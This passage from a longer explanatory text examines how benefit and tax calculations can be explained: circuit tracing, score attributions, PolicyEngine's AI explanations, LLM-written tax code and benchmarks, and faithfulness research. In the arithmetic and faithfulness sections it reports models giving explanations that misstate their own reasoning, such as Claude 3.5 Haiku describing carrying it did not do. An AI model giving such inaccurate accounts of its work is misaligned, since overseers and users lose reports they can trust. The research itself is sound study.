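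A graph like this resembles the household's dependency graph, with Texas as a derived value. But the researchers had to infer the nodes and their names, whereas the people who design a benefit scheme define theirs. The graph also applies to only one prompt, and it describes the replacement model, so it remains a hypothesis about the original model until such tests support it.

### Adding 36 and 59

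The graph for the sum of 36 and 59 contained two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other computed only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95.

When the researchers then asked the model how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again within this longer exchange and found the same two paths, with no sign of carrying.

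Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add through a separate process. The model's explanation was a correct way to add 36 and 59, so a reader who checked it would have found nothing wrong, even though it did not describe what the model had done. MYCIN could not produce this mismatch, because its answers to HOW came from the record of rules it had used.

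### How much the graphs cover

A trace of a benefit award accounts for the whole award, whereas circuit tracing covers only part of what a language model does. The size of that part depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the largest replacement model for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token | 50% |
| Share of influence from prompt to output that passes only through features, without correction terms | 61% |
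| Nodes removed by pruning, and behavior explained that was lost | about 90% and 20% |
| Prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% |

The 50 percent comes from prompts that Ameisen and colleagues chose to exclude easy predictions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report the 61 percent in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, and note that the other 39 percent of the influence passes through correction terms. These terms make the totals come out right, but nobody can interpret them. In a benefit trace, the equivalent would be a line for "other adjustments" with no rule behind it. The 25 percent is the researchers' own judgment, and they describe their published examples as success cases.

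The graphs are also too laborious to read for a benefits office to attach one to each decision letter. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort to interpret.

The original method also did not explain why the model attended to particular words. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extended the graphs to cover this. Several other groups have since rebuilt the method, according to a 2025 review on Neuronpedia, a website for research on how models work internally.

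### What 2026 research has added

Some newer work gives reasons for caution about the graphs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested Anthropic's type of replacement on a small artificial network whose true steps the researchers knew. The replacement produced the right outputs but turned a calculation with several steps into a set of single steps, losing the intermediate ones. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage this. In the benefit example, such a graph would have an arrow straight from wages to award and no threshold, so a claimant could not learn from it why a pay rise had no effect until her income passed 1,500.

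Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's replacement, whose features can act on several later layers at once, raised the share of influence without correction terms from 37 to 61 percent and shortened the average path through the graph from 3.7 steps to 2.3. They suggest that shorter paths simply pass through fewer correction terms. Some of the improvement in coverage may therefore come from skipped steps.

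Other researchers have applied the method more widely. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it on models that process images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) uses it on a model that generates images. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a replacement that agreed with a small language model on 98.7 percent of tokens. This is far above the 50 percent for Anthropic's 18-layer model, but the study measured it on its own prompts, 50 for each stage of the task, rather than on a broad sample of text.

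Recent studies have also weakened the premise that neurons have no readable meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in an open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have a single role in the network or one that matters far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If these results hold for other models, researchers may be able to draw graphs from a model's own units without using a replacement model. They would still have to discover what the units mean, whereas a benefit scheme defines "excess" in advance.

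Two further methods read a model's internal state more directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens, a technique that lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words, including reasoning steps that never appear in its output. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presents an improved version that finds the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably. These intermediate values are the nearest counterparts to the derived values in a trace. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put internal states into ordinary language and another to reconstruct the states from those descriptions. The descriptions became more informative during training,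 although the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

Complete graphs are no longer the main goal at two leading laboratories. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic toward monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading the output reveals less.

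### A fitted score inside fixed rules

In many systems, a statistical model produces a score and written rules turn it into a decision. Suppose the benefits office holds back a payment for inspection whenever a file's risk score is 0.70 or more. The household's score is 0.80, compared with 0.20 for a typical file. The model adds up points, and three facts account for the difference: a jump in wages (0.30), a recent move (0.18) and a late form (0.12).

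The trace of the hold has one step, which checks that the score of 0.80 is at least 0.70. It stops there, treating the score as a fact about the household, like the rent. To explain the score itself, the office has to attach an estimated attribution to that node. The letter should mark where the trace ends and the estimate begins, because the household can check the comparison with 0.70 but not the model's points.

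The hold needed all three facts, because the score would have been 0.50 without the wages, 0.62 without the move and 0.68 without the late form, all below the 0.70 cutoff. The exact Shapley values for the decision are therefore one third each. Passing the three contributions on to the decision in proportion would instead make the wages responsible for 50 percent of the hold, the move for 30 percent and the form for 20 percent. That method treats the cutoff as if it were linear, which it is not. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP works in a similar way on neural networks. It computes attributions for each component and multiplies them backward through the network, treating each component as if it were linear.

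It would help the household to know that the payment would have gone through if the form had arrived on time. The contributions to the score make the form look like the least important fact, and the trace does not mention it. The office can discover the form's effect by removing one fact at a time and running the model and the rule together each time. A model that does more than add points would need the same test, because its attributions would not show what happens when one fact changes.

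Besides old inputs and rules, the office now has to keep the score, the model version and the reference data used for the explanation. If it retrains the model in the spring, the same file may score 0.65, and an official using the new score to answer a complaint from the winter would find no reason for the hold.

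## Language models that explain or carry out rule-based calculations

A language model can add the prose explanation that a bare trace lacks. A claimant who would skip six lines of arithmetic may read a few sentences about her own rent and wages, and she can ask a follow-up question. How far she can rely on the answer depends on what calculated the figure. Software can combine language models with written rules in three ways, and the reader has something different to check in each.

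| Arrangement | What calculates | What the language model does | What the reader has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as narrator | A rules engine | Puts the trace into words | Whether the words match the trace |
| Model as translator | A solver | Turns the facts, and sometimes the law, into a program | Whether the program matches the facts and the law |
| Model alone | The model | Calculates and explains | Every line, including the parameters |

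### An engine calculates and a model explains

PolicyEngine is an open-source rules engine that covers hundreds of tax and benefit programs, according to Digital Government Hub's *PolicyEngine at Policy2Code Demo Day at BenCon 2024*. Few users could follow its calculations, so the developers added a button labeled "Explain with AI". Society in Silico's *AI Enters the Picture*, a chapter about the project, describes how it works:

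1. The engine calculates the household's taxes and benefits and keeps every intermediate value.
2. When the user clicks the button, the software sends the calculation tree, with its intermediate values and parameters, to the language model Claude.
3. Claude writes an explanation, with more detail for a tax professional than for a general user.

In one example, a family of four in Connecticut with an income of $47,000 qualifies for $475 a year from WIC, a nutrition program for mothers and young children. The explanation is that the family has a child under five and an income below 185 percent of the federal poverty level, but Claude does not work out the $475.

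The same division of labor can handle "what if" questions. The model turns the question into inputs, runs the engine again and reports the new result. Turning the question into inputs is an added step that can go wrong. If the model enters a monthly raise as a yearly one, the engine will correctly calculate the result for the wrong raise. Showing the changed inputs next to the answer would let the user notice the mistake.

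Intuit divides the work in a similar way in TurboTax, where the tax graph calculates the refund and a language model words the explanation. The older Explain Why feature filled in templates, so a person had approved every sentence. A language model can connect several lines of a return in one readable paragraph, but nobody reviews it before the customer sees it.

A model given the trace for the household whose award is 400 could make several kinds of error in its reply. A program that only looks up each number in the trace would catch one of them.

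| Sentence in the reply | Fault | Are all its numbers in the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your award is 400 because your income is 500 above the threshold." | Omits the rent cap | Yes |
| "Your income is above your threshold of 600." | Confuses the threshold with the rent cap | Yes |
| "The cap of 600 encourages tenants to find cheaper homes." | Invents a reason | Yes |
| "We reduced your award by 240." | Wrong amount | No |

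Society in Silico's chapter contains a convincing but wrong breakdown. It imagines a user who would lose 67 percent of any extra earnings and splits this into 22 percent federal income tax, 6 percent state tax, 7.65 percent payroll tax, 21 percent from the shrinking earned income credit and 10 percent from the shrinking child tax credit. The parts add up correctly, so checking the addition would not reveal the error. No family could lose both federal credits at once, because the earned income credit runs out at incomes below $70,000 and the child tax credit starts to shrink only at $200,000. The chapter gives the breakdown as an illustration, not as output from the engine.

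PolicyEngine lets users open the calculation behind an explanation, publishes the instructions it gives the model, and tests explanations on known cases. The chapter gives no error rate for those tests.

### Checking the wording automatically

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested a stricter safeguard. The subject is industrial monitoring, but the division of work is the same as in PolicyEngine. Fixed tests determine why a sensor reading has moved, for example because the process changed, the instrument failed or something corrupted the data. A language model then writes two or three sentences for the operator, who sees them only if they pass six rules:

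1. The reply has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the tests found.
3. Every number in it appears in the evidence, allowing for rounding.
4. The next step it recommends is on a list of permitted steps for that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. The explanation has at most 80 words.

If a reply breaks a rule, or the model does not answer, the operator gets a template filled in from the evidence. Four models wrote 1,300 explanations of 260 incidents, and all passed except four that lacked a closing bracket. When Klymenko deliberately made the model server fail, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds.

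The rules do little to measure quality. The smallest model quoted a measurement in only 14 percent of its explanations and mostly repeated the definition of the cause, while the largest quoted one in 65 percent. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations and found 46 faithful. The other four all came from one small model, whose errors included describing growing noise as a constant bias. Two explanations took a 40-second delay before the decision, which was in the evidence, to be the time a sensor had been stuck. Klymenko built the system and was the only rater, so an independent reader might find more faults.

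The fixed tests had picked the wrong cause in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the error, because the rules keep the text faithful to the decision even when the decision is wrong. When the models had to find the cause themselves from the same evidence, they were right in 47 to 59 percent of incidents, while the tests were right in 90 percent. Those models were small enough to run on one graphics card, so the gap is weak evidence about how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

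A benefits office could adapt the rules. The number rule would reject a correct statement that the award falls by 40 percent of the excess, because the trace contains 0.4 and not 40. The office would have to list both forms. It could also require the reply to mention every value between the award and the inputs, which would catch a reply that leaves out the rent cap. Invented reasons are harder to catch, because nothing in the trace would contradict a false statement about the cap's purpose. The office could write the reason itself, as fixed text, and tell the model to give no other. It would still need people to read a sample of the letters.

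*Moxia* (2026) avoids these problems by keeping the model out of the explanation. Its language model only picks out the quantities in a mathematical question, such as n = 7 and k = 3. Ordinary code calculates the answer and records each step, and a separate program prints the recorded steps. That program does not receive the question and cannot add a step, so a one-step calculation gets a one-line explanation. Like those from MYCIN's templates and Explain Why, which worked on the same principle, these explanations can answer only the questions their designers expected.

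With a model as narrator, the reader has to compare the paragraph with the trace, so the office has to show her both.

### A model translates and a solver calculates

This arrangement does not require the rules to be written as code beforehand. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) had language models write programs in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and then asks a question. The Prolog engine finds the answer by working backward from the question, much as MYCIN did.

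They used a set of test cases called SARA, which covers nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity. People had written its 376 cases and translated every case and section into Prolog by hand. Jurayj and colleagues used the 100 cases that ask how much tax someone owes, and compared three methods:

- **Direct.** The model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax itself.
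- **Own translation.** The model turns both the statutes and the case into a Prolog program, and the engine runs it.
- **Expert rules.** The engine uses the hand-written translation of the statutes. The model translates only the facts of the case, with the five most similar cases and their translations as examples.

An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. If a program did not run properly or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer. In some runs it also gave none unless two separate attempts agreed. The results for GPT-5 were:

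| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| Own translation | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| Expert rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| Expert rules, two attempts agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers when it translated the statutes into programs, but mainly because many of the programs failed to run. The older model o3 did better with translation, getting 75 cases right compared with 56 by the direct method. Expert rules helped most models, including GPT-4.1, which rose from 48 correct answers to 87. Models trained to reason at length were less successful at copying the style of the examples. With expert rules, DeepSeek-V3 got 78 cases right, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from the same base, got 40.

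### What the cost estimate leaves out

The cost is the lowest price at which a company could offer the service if it paid for its own mistakes. Jurayj and colleagues count three kinds of cost and average them over the 100 cases:

- If the answer is too high, the company pays the whole excess.
- If the answer is too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10 percent of the true tax, the company pays a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall.
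- If there is no answer, the company pays $270, the average cost of filing a return according to the IRS.

Smaller shortfalls cost nothing, which explains why, in the table, asking for two matching answers removes three errors but nearly doubles the cost. With one attempt, five unanswered cases account for $13.50 of the $15.78 total, and nine wrong answers account for the other $2.28. With two attempts, ten unanswered cases account for $27.00 and six wrong answers again account for $2.28, so the three errors that the second attempt removed had apparently cost nothing.

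A taxpayer who owes $4,000 and is told she owes nothing would be such a case. She still owes the $4,000, usually with interest, so the estimate is too low for her. The paper's discussion also attributes the $15.78 to the system with two attempts, but its results give that figure for one attempt.

### An exact trace of a wrong translation

A solver's trace shows exactly how the engine applied the program's rules to its facts, but the language model may have made a mistake when it translated the case into that program. For example, if the benefit claimant writes that her elder child lives with his father during the week, and the scheme counts only children who live with the claimant, the model might still record two children. The engine would then correctly derive an award of 400 from the wrong fact, when the award for one child is 300. The trace would contain the line "children: 2", so a caseworker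 who knows the scheme's definition could catch the mistake.

With expert rules, the caseworker only has to check a short list of facts like this one. When the model also translates the statute, it writes new rules for every case. Two claimants could then get different versions of the same law, and a lawyer would have to review each program. Requiring two matching answers reduces but does not remove this problem, since the same model can misread a passage twice. GPT-5's own translations agreed in 36 cases, and both were wrong in five of those.

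### Translating the rules once

An agency can avoid the repeated legal review by having a model write the rules once, testing them and then leaving them alone. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, did this for 26 American tax forms:

1. A program extracts every line of a form, along with its official instruction.
2. A language model writes a separate function for each calculated line.
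3. The functions run on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, which supply the right value for every line.
4. Where a line comes out wrong, the model rewrites its function, and the loop repeats until all the lines match.
5. The researchers freeze the program and test it on returns that accountants wrote separately.

The resulting program has more than 10,000 lines of code in Lean, a language that also supports mathematical proofs. With GPT-6, the finished program got every line of every test return right. This accuracy is probably due mostly to the model, because GPT-6 reached 95 percent on the 2025 returns in a single pass without repair. Repairing one line at a time raised GPT-5.5 from 17.5 to 95 percent, but Claude Opus 5.5 reached 95 percent with ordinary debugging and only 85 percent with line-by-line repair.

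A perfect score on test returns does not show that the code is right in every situation, because the returns may not reach every branch of the tax rules, such as a cap that applies only to some people. The sample returns used for repair ran only 44 percent of the branches, and the test returns ran 73 percent. Han and colleagues also took 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and had an AI agent try to prove that each always gives the same result as a reference version. The agent proved this for 43 and found inputs on which the other seven differ from the reference. Six of the differences were errors in the generated code, and one was an error in the reference version, which gave widowed taxpayers an amount of $400,000 where the instructions say $200,000.

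*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* compared tax functions written by language models with TAXSIM, a tax simulator that economists use, on 2,000 returns. In one income range, the functions differed from TAXSIM by $2 to $52 because they reduced an exemption in steps of $2,500, as the statute requires, while TAXSIM approximates the steps with a smooth line. The source text mattered more. Functions written from the statute edition alone often missed the alternative minimum tax, a second tax calculation that applies to some higher earners, on the 84 returns that owed it. Functions written from the study's own bundle of legal material computed it on all 84.

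Language models can also make mistakes when benefit programs interact. In late 2024, PolicyEngine's team had AI agents write code for policy analysis. According to Society in Silico, the agents coded each benefit correctly by itself but missed how Britain's Universal Credit interacts with Housing Benefit. Models have improved a great deal since then, but tests that cover one form at a time would not reveal this kind of mistake.

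Once the program is frozen, it is a rules engine, and the language model doesn't calculate anyone's tax. An auditor still has to compare the code with the law, but only once for each version, and can do so line by line because each function matches one line of a form.

### A model calculates by itself

A chatbot can also work out the answer itself from the facts. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025), in *TaxCalcBench*, tested this on 51 fairly simple federal tax returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81 percent of the lines right but only 32 percent of the returns, because one wrong line usually makes the lines that depend on it wrong too. When lines within $5 of the correct figure counted as right, it got 52 percent of the returns right.

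Many of the small errors came from using the wrong method. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the 10 and 12 percent tax rates without any arithmetic errors and got $2,789. The official answer is $2,792, because people with taxable income below $100,000 must use a tax table, which gives everyone between $26,000 and $26,050 the tax on the midpoint, $26,025.

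In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to express an income of $28,125 as a percentage of the poverty line. It divided correctly but used a poverty line of $15,060 when the form called for the previous year's $14,580. Checking only the division would not have revealed this error. The model also made up names for several of the form's lines.

Han and colleagues ran newer models on the same benchmark, with returns for the 2025 tax year. The table shows the share of returns that were entirely right.

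| Model | Alone | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |

These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because Congress changed several rules for the later tax year. The gain from web search suggests that many errors came from missing or outdated rules. GPT-6 got 38 percent of returns right unaided, but it wrote a program that got all of them right. The strongest models currently seem better at writing a tax calculation as code than at doing it in text.

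Long chains of steps are part of the reason. In the 26 forms, some lines depend on 30 successive calculations. A model that did each step correctly 99 percent of the time would complete all 30 without a mistake only about 74 percent of the time. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in the longer chains.

### Contradictory and missing facts

Real taxpayers also give incomplete or inconsistent information. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, altered SARA cases by either removing a necessary number or adding a sentence that contradicted another. In one case, Alice and Bob file separately, and the altered version also said that they file jointly. GPT-5 mini answered $6,621 for both versions.

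The four most accurate of the six models tested gave the original answer in 63 to 76 percent of the contradictory cases, with no sign of a problem, and declined to answer in at most 15 percent. They almost never gave the original answer when a number was missing. But when Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models only to check whether the facts were consistent, the models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. Adding this check before the calculation made all six models decline to answer in 70 to 83 percent of the contradictory cases, and lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most about five percentage points.

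The check worked much less well for contradictions about dependents, partly because a person can have a child who does not legally count as a dependent. It was also no use for finding missing facts, because it reported something missing in 80 percent of the unaltered cases.

A rules engine's form has one box for filing status, so the taxpayer has to choose and the choice appears in the trace, whereas a language model that reads a free-text description may choose a status without saying so. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tests whether models ask for missing facts. In the test, an AI agent prepares a return for a simulated taxpayer, who holds back some of the facts and answers only the specific questions the agent asks. The group has tested nine models and reports that tax filing remains challenging for them.

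### Do a model's own explanations predict what it will do?

A model that calculates by itself can also write out its steps, but that text is not a record of the calculation. Circuit tracing showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by one method but described a different one. This matters less for a single tax return, because if every rule, parameter and sum in the written steps is right, the answer is right, however the model reached it. A reader who wants to know how the model will treat the next case needs an explanation that matches how it calculates.

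Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case, usually a real record that differs in no more than two features, such as the patient's age.
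3. Five other models predict how the first model will answer the similar case, once without its explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 76 percent, for example, the gain is 6 of the remaining 30 points, or 20 percent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. The gain was 43 percent for questions about diabetes and 6 percent for moral dilemmas.

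Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked nearly as well. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 36 percent with a model's own explanation and 32 percent with another model's. Models' own explanations helped more in every family, which supports the paper's conclusion that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But most of the gain seems to come from having any sensible explanation of the case, so the gain is weak evidence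 that an explanation describes what the model did.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used both people and language models as predictors. The human participants saw general-knowledge questions with GPT-4's answers and predicted its answers to altered versions. Like the models, they were more accurate with the explanations. The weaker predictor model gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15. Explanations that a model wrote after answering helped as much as the longer reasoning it wrote before answering.

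Both studies used yes-or-no questions. A tax calculation is a harder test because a reader would have to predict an amount, and a gain of a third of the possible improvement would still leave many wrong predictions. With a rules engine, she can change the wages and run the same rules again instead of predicting the result. An auditor who wants to know how a language model treats claimants in general has to run it on many cases with known answers, including contradictory ones, and repeat the test whenever the agency changes the model.
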